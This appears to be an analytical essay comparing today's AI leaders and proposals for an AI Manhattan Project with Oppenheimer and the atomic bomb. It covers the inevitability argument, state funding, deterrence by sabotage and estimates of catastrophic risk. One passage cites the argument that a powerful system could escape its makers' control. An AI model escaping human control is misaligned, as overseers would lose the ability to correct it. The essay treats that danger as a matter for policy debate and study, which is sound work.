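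Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that really "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", and smiled awkwardly.

At the same meeting, Hassabis had given some of the usual arguments for building AI. He called DeepMind an "Apollo Program" that would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and he described artificial scientists working on climate change, disease and poverty. Hinton's answer was more memorable because he admitted that he enjoyed the work too much to stop.

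Khatchadourian, not Hinton, made the connection to Oppenheimer, calling the word "sweet" an echo. He wrote that Oppenheimer had made the remark "of the bomb", which blurs the difference between the atomic and hydrogen bombs. Hinton also used the word more loosely than Oppenheimer, who was talking about a particular design he had seen on a blackboard. The prospect of discovery, which Hinton was talking about, can attract a scientist for decades before there is any design to admire.

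The danger also seemed distant to Hinton, who told Bostrom that he did not expect AI of this kind before 2070. At about the time of that conversation, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, was warning colleagues against such confidence. He told them the story of Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

When Hinton left Google in 2023, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's sentence when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. Khatchadourian was therefore right that Hinton was echoing Oppenheimer. Metz added that Hinton no longer said it. Hinton had come to think that machines smarter than people were much closer than he had supposed, and he now consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done the work if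 he hadn't.

The two men moved in opposite directions. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb when it became practical, while Hinton dropped Oppenheimer's phrase when dangerous AI began to look practical. His 2015 answer is still the more useful evidence of motive, because it was unflattering and he volunteered it. It describes someone who saw a grave risk and carried on, but for the pleasure of finding things out. Historic importance doesn't come into it. (Mallaby's biography applies the phrase to Hassabis as well.)

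### Altman's paraphrase and the speech of November 1945

"Technology happens because it is possible," Altman told Metz at their dinner in 2019, attributing the thought to Oppenheimer. The closest match is a sentence Rhodes quotes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, in which Oppenheimer says that the deep things in science are found because it was possible to find them. Altman's change from science to technology matters because people have to decide to build a uranium plant in Tennessee or a data centre, whereas Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission while looking for something else.

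In a talk to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director, Oppenheimer went through the reasons people had given for joining the project. The laboratory has published the text as Oppenheimer's *Farewell, Los Alamos*. People had feared that the enemy would get the bomb first. Some were curious or wanted adventure. Others thought the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it, or that the United States was the country least likely to cause a disaster. He believed all of these reasons and had probably given them all himself, but he warned that what people say about their motives is not always adequate.

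Then he gave what he considered the real reason, which was that the work was "an organic necessity" and "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing." This is the closest the speech comes to Altman's paraphrase. But Oppenheimer explained the necessity by scientists' belief that it is good to learn how the world works and to give humanity the greatest possible power to control it. In his account, people with those beliefs build the bomb, whereas Altman leaves out the people and describes the technology as simply happening.

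Earlier in the same talk, Oppenheimer said that the bomb had involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he didn't feel he or his colleagues had learned very much, in a deep sense, from working on it. If so, his appeal to the love of knowledge is a poor explanation for two years of weapons engineering. It better explains Hinton's research on neural networks.

The paraphrase also leaves out Oppenheimer's view that a scientist must be "willing to take the consequences". He spent most of the talk on those consequences. He criticized people who tried to "wiggle out" by dwelling on the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, although he was sure the benefits were real. He was equally critical of those who called the bomb just another weapon. He wanted his audience to accept that they had helped to cause a very grave crisis.

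He also proposed a temporary arrangement that nations would revise after a year or two. A joint atomic energy commission would develop peaceful uses, with powers that heads of state could not override. The plan also required that countries exchange scientists and students and that "no bombs be made". He objected to America's claim to sole responsibility for the weapon, because there were 140 million Americans and two billion people on earth. He ended by reminding the scientists that they were "men, too", and that their deepest bonds were with everyone else.

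In its introduction to excerpts titled *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, the Nuclear Museum rightly notes that he justified the pursuit of the bomb as inevitable rather than apologizing for it. He thought scientists could not have stopped the work, but he still thought governments could agree to make no more bombs.

Altman has also called for regulation, so it would be unfair to say he ignores what comes after the invention. But someone who invokes Oppenheimer's authority for the first half of the speech should also be held to the rest, which is awkward for Altman. Oppenheimer told his audience that you cannot be a scientist unless you believe that sharing your knowledge with anyone interested is of the highest value, and OpenAI does not publish how it builds its strongest models.

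### Is a technology inevitable once it is possible?

The inevitability argument, that a technology will be built because it can be, usually arrives as a single sentence. Spelled out as a defence of the person building it, it has four steps:

1. Nature permits the technology.
2. Enough people want it that somebody will build it sooner or later.
3. One person's refusal therefore makes no important difference.
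4. So that person does nothing wrong by building it.

Altman's sentence covers the first two steps and leaves the listener to supply the others.

The history of the hydrogen bomb is good evidence for the second step. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, less than a year after the American test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen any American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Oppenheimer had moved towards the same view by 1954, when he told the hearing that it had probably been "wholly beyond our power" to prevent the Russians from getting ahead with the weapon.

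The history of nuclear weapons is evidence against it. In 1945 Oppenheimer expected atomic bombs to be cheap and not too hard to make, and said that they would be universal "if people wish to make them universal". Dozens of countries could have built them since then, but only nine have them today. South Africa built a few and later dismantled them. Treaties, threats and alliances explain much of this, and people chose all of them.

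The third step is weaker, because it treats each country or company as if it would act the same way whatever the others did. If one of them helped prompt the others to compete, their efforts are poor evidence that it made no difference. Oppenheimer told Gray he could not guarantee that the Russians would never have had a bomb if the United States had done nothing about the atom during the war, but he believed they would have taken much longer. American success had shown that a bomb could be built and given it prestige, and spies had stolen some of the details. Similarly, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and other companies rushed out rivals.

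Oppenheimer also testified that the United States might have had a hydrogen bomb by about 1948 if it had had good ideas in 1945 and wanted to use them. Without the ideas of 1951, he said, it would probably still not have had one in 1954. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article written after the government declassified the committee's 1949 report, judged that the advice Truman overruled had been basically correct.

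For AI, the most persuasive version of the argument is economic. Early in his career, Bostrom predicted that demand would build up across medicine, finance, entertainment and defence. He told The New Yorker that a one per cent improvement in an algorithm that recommends books is worth a lot to Amazon. Companies therefore have a reason to keep making improvements, even if no president approves a crash programme. This makes progress of some kind very hard to stop. The argument applies less to the most powerful systems, which need so much money and computing power that only a few companies can build them, so the choices of a few executives matter a good deal.

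The fourth step also doesn't follow from the other three. Even if somebody was certain to build the hydrogen bomb, those who built it were responsible for how they did it and what they told the government about it. Oppenheimer's remark about taking the consequences would make no sense otherwise. People who make the counterfactual argument try to fill this gap by adding that others would be less careful, but that is a claim about particular people and needs its own evidence.

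Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also make it easier for researchers to carry on with their work. At the Royal Society, a man in the audience objected that nobody could control even basic computer worms, and that people would end up working with AI, or for it. Bostrom replied that some people thought control was hopeless and others thought it would take care of itself, and that both views implied "we don't have to make any effort now".

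Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor at Baylor University, calls the attitude in the 1954 sentence the "Oppenheimer Principle" and criticizes technologists for living by it. He objects to leaving the argument about what to do until after the technical success. By then a company has investors and customers, or an army has a weapon, and the inventor may no longer have much say, as happened with Szilard's petition of July 1945.

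The best reply is that people argue badly about things that don't exist yet. The 1949 committee spent its time on a design that would probably never have worked. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this as a general problem. He said that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time the harms are clear, it has become hard to change. On this view, Oppenheimer's order of events is regrettable but often unavoidable.

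That defends research better than it defends what comes after. Oppenheimer separated the two in 1949, when he told Conant that it would be folly not to explore the hydrogen bomb and then signed a report against an all-out effort to build it. An AI lab could likewise study a capability and argue about what to do with it before training or releasing a system that has it.

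## Could AGI be built the way the bomb was?

Several Americans have proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, beginning with Altman in 2015, but no government has publicly set out to build AGI as the United States built the bomb. A state project could help a lot, but money is what AI developers need least, because American technology companies already spend several times what a project of the same relative size would cost.

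### How the original worked

Stine (2009) compared the Manhattan Project with the Moon landings and with decades of energy research in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, written for Congress. The bomb and Moon programmes each had a single concrete goal and one customer, the government. Energy research had several conflicting goals, and its products had to sell. By then, people were already proposing Manhattan Projects for other purposes. In June 2009 the House of Representatives rejected one for energy independence by 256 votes to 172.

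About 80 percent of the roughly $1.9 billion spent on the bomb through the end of 1945 paid for the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). Los Alamos, where most of the famous stories take place, got 4 percent. Wellerstein argues that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one, and Oppenheimer told Congress much the same in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

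Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the project paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a $512 million plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster. A second plant, which cost $478 million, used magnets to bend the paths of charged uranium atoms and separate them by weight. A third, much cheaper plant used heat. Reactors at Hanford made plutonium, the other bomb fuel. The project also built heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in those reactors, but hardly needed them.

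Private companies did much of this work under government contract. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly because people had accused it of profiteering in the First World War.

In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show that the workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. Because workers kept leaving and being replaced, he estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20 percent a month, with three resignations for every dismissal.

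The project had cost $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, about fifteen times an early estimate of about $148 million. Groves could overspend so heavily because hardly anyone was in a position to object. Stine cites Groves's own account of how the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department in effect a blank cheque for a project they knew almost nothing about. The secrecy extended to hiring. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, was told "No, can't tell you. Secret!" when he asked at his job interview what he would be doing, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*

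### Altman's email to Musk

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court documents and emails that OpenAI published, reproduces the email.

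He then asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran, should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so people. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the staff would get start-up-style pay if it worked.

Altman borrowed the Manhattan Project's idea of gathering the best people in one place to race a rival, with Google as the rival instead of Germany. He left out the army, the secrecy and the factories. He also planned for AGI to belong to the world, which the government had never intended for the bomb.

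He also had a very small budget in mind. In February 2016 he asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails, an archive of technology executives' correspondence. The Manhattan Project spent $20 million in less than six days in August 1944, even before adjusting for inflation. OpenAI soon found that AI needed data centres, much as the bomb had needed factories, and turned to Microsoft to pay for them.

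### Proposals for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to become involved in building AGI. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts that "somewhere around 26/27" the mood in Washington will turn sombre and officials will ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project. By then, he thinks, it will be clear that AI is a decisive military technology, that China has its own large effort, and perhaps that Chinese spies have got into the American labs. He expects the government to work with the labs more as the Pentagon works with its big contractors than by sending soldiers to seize OpenAI, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

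He predicts this will happen whether or not anyone likes it. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts his premises about spending, capability and military importance but denies that a state takeover follows from them. I think the reply is right about the logic, because armed forces also depend on aircraft and computers, and they buy both from companies. Something more has to be true of AI before the state needs to run the research itself.

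Many advocates of a state project argue for it on security grounds. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party, and gives this as the reason for deeper government involvement. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this argument because it had army guards, censors and barbed wire, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

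But theft would do more damage now. The Soviet Union had the design in 1945 and still needed four years to build the reactors and test a bomb. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a thief who copied them would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. So even though state security failed in the 1940s, there is a good case for AI labs to have stronger security than start-ups usually do. The government could require or support that without taking over the research.

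The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, was the first official body to propose such a project. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). The commission wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies large multi-year contracts, which is closer to the DuPont arrangement than to a government laboratory. Congress has not set up the programme.

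### The Genesis Mission after a year

President Donald Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, in November 2025, compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is quite different from building a bomb. The Energy Department, which inherited the bomb laboratories, is to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The programme supported 297 separate pieces of research in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The department calls the aim "super intelligence for science", but the money does not go into a single race for AGI.

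About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to their models (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A November 2026 Senate draft would provide at most about $468 million for Genesis work, and Congress had not agreed on a final figure by late that month.

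Darío Gil, the official in charge, told Wilkinson that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress. He gives its committees demonstrations and technical help, and says that funding limits him. Groves never had to do any of this. Members of Congress can now ask what a programme is for and then cut its funding. That is healthier for democracy, but it also shows that taking the Manhattan Project's name brings little of its authority.

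### What the same share of output would buy today

The share of the country's output that the Manhattan Project used is a better measure of the effort than its cost adjusted for inflation. Even after that adjustment, $2.2 billion looks small because the American economy is so much larger now.

The project spent most in 1944. Monthly figures that Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, posted beneath Wellerstein's article add up to $939 million for that year. American output in 1944 was about $224 billion, so the share was 0.42 percent, in line with the 0.4 percent that Stine gives. (A note to her table puts the peak in 1946, but spending had fallen to $281 million by then.)

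FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* put American output at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Output grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That brings it to about $33 trillion, 0.4 percent of which is $132 billion.

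For comparison, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the capital spending that five companies expect for 2026, mostly on data centres, chips and other AI infrastructure.

| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.94 billion | 0.4% |
| The same share in 2026 | $132 billion | 0.4% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.67% |
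| Alphabet (Google), 2026 | up to $205 billion | 0.62% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about $170 billion | 0.52% |
| Meta, 2026 | up to $145 billion | 0.44% |
| SpaceX, including xAI, 2026 | up to $88 billion | 0.27% |
| All five companies | up to $828 billion | 2.5% |
| Genesis Mission, Senate draft for 2027 | up to $0.47 billion | 0.001% |

The five companies' combined spending is about six times the Manhattan Project's peak share, and four of them each exceed that share. This somewhat overstates AI spending, because part of the money pays for warehouses, rockets and data centres for ordinary business, some of it goes abroad, and several of the figures are upper limits. If only half the money went to AI in the United States, the total would still be about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

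Berg and Ho asked in July 2025 what a government could do with money on this scale. Their estimate, for the research group Epoch AI, assumes that the government starts the project and pools the companies' computing power. They measure the result in the number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model, and work it out roughly as follows:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80 percent of that buys hardware.
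2. Chips deliver 30 percent more operations per dollar each year, and simpler arithmetic doubles their speed.
3. The chips train one model for 100 days, running at 40 percent of their full speed.

A budget of $244 billion would pay for about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, well over 5,000 times the roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4. However, Berg and Ho calculate the $244 billion from the American space agency's peak share of output in the 1960s. They put the Manhattan Project's share at $122 billion in 2025 money, which would pay for about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, still nearly 3,000 times as many as GPT-4 took.

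Berg and Ho made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's chip sales and pooling the AI chips in the United States, which gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 lies between the two estimates. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and they think gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. They concede that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that training runs this large need smaller trial runs first, which take time.

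Companies have since raised their spending far beyond the $244 billion a year in this calculation. The state could still concentrate computing power, because the chips are divided among rival companies, which use many of them to serve customers. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the hardware would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and by itself bring progress forward by about a year. They don't consider what the companies' customers would do in the meantime.

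### Could a state project succeed without starting a war?

Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued against an AI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They share its supporters' premise that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability could dominate everyone else. They reason that China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival and try to stop it. China could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, or as a last resort bomb its data centres. They expect fear of such sabotage to deter each side from a bid for dominance, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

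In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork, a hydroelectric plant that made heavy water for the German atomic programme, and American bombers attacked the plant that November. The United States could build its own factories, such as those at Oak Ridge, slowly and above ground because its enemies couldn't reach them, but distance doesn't protect a large data centre today from cyberattack.

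The argument is weaker as a plan for stability. Both sides can recognise a missile launch, but progress towards a dominant AI is gradual and some of it comes from better methods that satellites can't detect, so a government could easily misjudge when to strike. The argument also applies whoever owns the project, because China would have the same reason to sabotage a private American lab that was close to such a system. A state project would mainly make the intention harder to deny.

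Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a system powerful enough to guarantee military victory, as the case for racing assumes, would also be powerful enough to provoke a war, escape its makers' control, and let whoever commands it do without voters and courts. These dangers grow with the strength of the case for racing, so its supporters can't ignore them.

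Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer that nobody build it and would race only because it expected the other to. People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back. In a trust dilemma, both sides will keep that promise as long as each can check on the other, so Katzke and Futerman recommend working on verification.

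Whether a government would prefer a mutual halt depends largely on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of the system. A government that thought it could win safely would rather win, and would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner holds something like this view, arguing that a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down and make the system safe at the critical moment. But rivals who know about the lead have a strong reason to close it, and the people running the project would have to give up some of their advantage just when it looked most valuable.

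### Public control, and a CERN for AI

Amodei's worry about AI being developed outside government is a separate argument for state involvement. It is about legitimacy and would hold even if China had no AI programme. But the history of the bomb supports his caution about a government takeover. The Manhattan Project answered to the president and very few others. Harry Truman, as vice president, did not learn what it was for until he succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945. An AI project run the same way would be publicly owned, but the public would have little say in it.

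Amodei has asked for testing and auditing by outsiders, which is closer to how governments regulate drugs and aircraft. This approach leaves companies in charge of the research but requires the state to understand the technology well enough to judge it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this kind of relationship between companies and the state can be hostile.

Hassabis prefers an international model. In interviews in 2025, he called for scientists from many countries to work together on the last steps to AGI, in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He also proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and some form of supervision by many governments.

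CERN grew out of the same generation's experience with the bomb. Rabi, who had called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949, proposed a shared European laboratory at a UNESCO meeting in 1950, and twelve countries founded it in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, which makes it nearly the opposite of Los Alamos. It is also an attractive answer to Katzke and Futerman's problem, because governments that share a laboratory can see what it is doing.

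CERN's model would be hard to reproduce for AI. Its member states could be generous because particle physics offered them no weapon and very little to sell, whereas AGI would offer a weapon and products to sell. CERN also runs on less than $2 billion a year, under a hundredth of what Amazon alone is investing, so governments would have to find far more money or persuade the companies to hand over their data centres. And if an AGI laboratory published everything, as CERN does, any government or criminal group with enough chips could copy the work.

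Hassabis's proposal is therefore closer to what Oppenheimer wanted after the war than to anything he did during it. Oppenheimer's failed plan would also have given the dangerous work to an international body. Hassabis would have to persuade governments as well as companies with shareholders, including his own.

### Which features carry over

The industrial side of the Manhattan Project carries over best to AGI. Gosling compares the project's plants, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry, and AI now similarly has fairly small research groups that depend on enormous plants. Governments can also still give a project priority. The Manhattan Project had first claim on scarce materials. Berg and Ho point to the Defense Production Act as the modern equivalent, which the United States invoked more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. A determined president could probably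 get power stations and chips to one site faster than any company could.

Several labs are already trying to build AGI, so one can fail without ending the effort, much as the Manhattan Project pursued several technical routes at once. But this offers less protection against failure than Groves had, because the leading labs all train large neural networks in broadly similar ways. A flaw in that approach would affect them all, whereas a leaking barrier in the gaseous diffusion plant did not affect the electromagnetic separation of uranium.

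Secrecy would be much harder to copy. Listed companies tell investors what they are building, anyone can buy satellite pictures of a data centre, and researchers take what they know with them when they change labs. A government could hide its methods and perhaps its results, but it could hardly hide the project itself, so it would lack the secrecy that let the United States work undisturbed in the 1940s.

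AI also lacks the single customer that the bomb had. AI labs already sell to businesses and the public, and they rely on those sales to attract investment. A state project would have to take the technology away from its customers or run alongside companies still selling it. Stine saw the same difficulty in a Manhattan Project for energy.

The Manhattan Project's fixed goal may be the hardest part to reproduce. In 1941 physicists could estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and in July 1945 they learned immediately from the Trinity test whether their design worked. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error rate will fall as they add computing power, but not which abilities it will gain. They also disagree about what would count as AGI, so no single test could settle whether they had built it.

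There is also no obvious place to stop. A system that could do all human intellectual work could also help design its successor, and a rival's progress would always be a reason to continue. The Manhattan Project had a far clearer goal and still kept assembling bombs after Japan surrendered.

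## Do the people who make the comparison knowingly accept a grave risk?

Amodei, by his own account, knowingly accepts a grave risk. He puts the chance that AI leads to something like the collapse of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and he continues to build it. Altman and Hassabis have also called the danger serious, but they have been less willing to estimate its probability.

The makers of the atomic bomb also had to ask whether they were taking a risk this large, because the first explosion might have ended all life on Earth. They answered the question with a calculation, which nobody has yet managed to do for AI.

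### Igniting the atmosphere

When Oppenheimer's group of theorists met at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, and the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, as light nuclei do in stars. The energy they released might then make neighbouring nuclei fuse, until all the air had burned. There was a similar worry about the hydrogen in the oceans.

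Bethe checked Teller's figures and found the idea "incredibly impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Oppenheimer still took the question to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's Chicago laboratory. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that the two men decided they had to press ahead while trying to work out the danger, because German physicists might be building a bomb for Hitler. They carried on before they had a full answer, though they could still have stopped.

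The fullest calculation now public is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so the reasoning before Trinity may have differed in detail.

A fire spreads only if each newly heated patch of air gains more energy than it loses. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged, so they repel one another and fuse only when they collide at enormous speed. The fragments fly off with a great deal of energy, which they share with the particles around them, including seven electrons for every nitrogen nucleus. A fast electron gives off radiation whenever a nucleus bends its path, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the air nearby. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that hot air would lose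 energy faster than fusion could supply it, whatever the temperature.

They deliberately chose assumptions that made the fire seem more likely. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. That put the likelihood of a reaction at about sixteen times the highest value physicists had measured when they fired neutrons at nitrogen.

Even so, the safety margin shrank as the temperature rose. At a little over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the middle of an atomic explosion, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The danger would begin with a ball of air more than 100 metres across, and heating it would take over a million kilograms of bomb fuel, burned completely, with all the energy going into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.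 In a much larger fireball, the radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more of their energy. (Physicists call this the inverse Compton effect, after the same Arthur Compton.)

Even so, the three men could not rule out a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

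In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity in July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make its risks look small. But his letter suggests that some of those at Trinity were less certain than the 1946 report implies.

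On the day of the test, some people took the danger much more seriously than others. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the test would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe told the science journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that this thought had never occurred to him. He had worried that the initiator, a small part he had helped to design, would fail. Yet Bethe (1946), explaining the physics to the public in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the concern "very well taken".

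### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Compton, published in The American Weekly in 1959, fourteen years after the test. According to Nautilus, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. But Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million.

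Three in a million is a limit that Compton set in advance, whereas one in three million is an estimate of the danger and is nine times smaller. Horgan later wrote more cautiously, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that Compton "allegedly" gave Buck the figure. It spread after the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated it in 1975.

Neither number could have come directly from a calculation like LA-602, which produces a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability. Bethe made much the same point in 1976, when he wrote in reply to Dudley that ignition was not a matter of probability because it was impossible.

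If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was less cautious than it sounds. A little over two billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test, so that was no longer the choice.

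The Nobel laureate physicist Percy Bridgman objected to this way of reasoning. In a 1946 letter, written before the navy set off an atomic bomb under water, he warned that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had been careless. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to Groves.

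### What the AI leaders' numbers cover

People in AI call the probability of disaster "p(doom)", but they use "doom" for several different events. Amodei first gave his range of 10 to 25 percent on a podcast in October 2023, as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included people or governments misusing AI and AI provoking conflict between them. When Chang put the range to him in 2026, she called it the chance of "civilizational collapse". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. A war that ruined most countries would fit Amodei's and Chang's descriptions but not Nolan's.

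| Person | Date | Stated chance | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Musk, head of xAI | February 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation" | None given |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | Above zero; no figure | Catastrophe from AI | None given |
| Amodei | October 2023; reaffirmed in 2026 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given |
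| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Death of all humans | 10 years |

Chang recorded her interview with Amodei on 30 April 2026, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which means research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. He is not a company head, but his estimate is the most exact of these because it names both an event and a period. (Even so, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, turned his "next decade" into "by 2030".)

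In May 2023, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability, so someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand could have signed it.

Amodei's lower figure, 10 percent, is more than 30,000 times the limit that Compton supposedly set. The two numbers come from different kinds of reasoning, so their ratio doesn't measure how dangerous AI is compared with Trinity.

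### A physical bound and a personal estimate

LA-602 considers one mechanism, assumes the worst at each step and shows that the reaction would still die out. Another physicist can check each step or measure how nitrogen behaves, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's character or politics.

What remains is the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake. In a 2010 paper called *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that for very small risks this can matter more than the calculated figure. Their reasoning comes to this:

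P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

Suppose, for illustration, that the ignition argument had one chance in 1,000 of being seriously flawed, and that if it was flawed, there was one chance in 100 that the air would burn. The risk from a flawed argument alone would then be one in 100,000, about three times Compton's limit. Weapon designers did make serious mistakes. In March 1954, a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo exploded with a force of about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly treated one of its ingredients as inert.

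Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 percent is his judgement of how companies, governments and AI systems will behave. He told Chang that the probability comes from the technology itself and from there being many countries and many companies, with new companies forming wherever somebody leaves a gap. Nobody can measure these things the way one can measure a nuclear reaction. Two honest, well-informed people can reach very different numbers, and because a civilisation collapses at most once, there are no past cases to check them against. Hassabis declined to name a figure for a similar reason, saying that it would imply more precision than anybody has.

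Hinton has been unusually open about how he reached his estimate of the risk. He said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50 percent, but that he quoted a lower one because people he respected were less worried. Taking their opinions into account is sensible, but it means that these estimates are partly based on one another. Shendruk goes further and argues that no data support such figures and that they make a guess look authoritative.

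I don't think that makes the estimates useless. A person who says 20 percent tells others how worried he is, and they can ask whether he acts accordingly. The estimate can also change with what people do about the risk, whereas people's opinions don't affect whether nitrogen burns.

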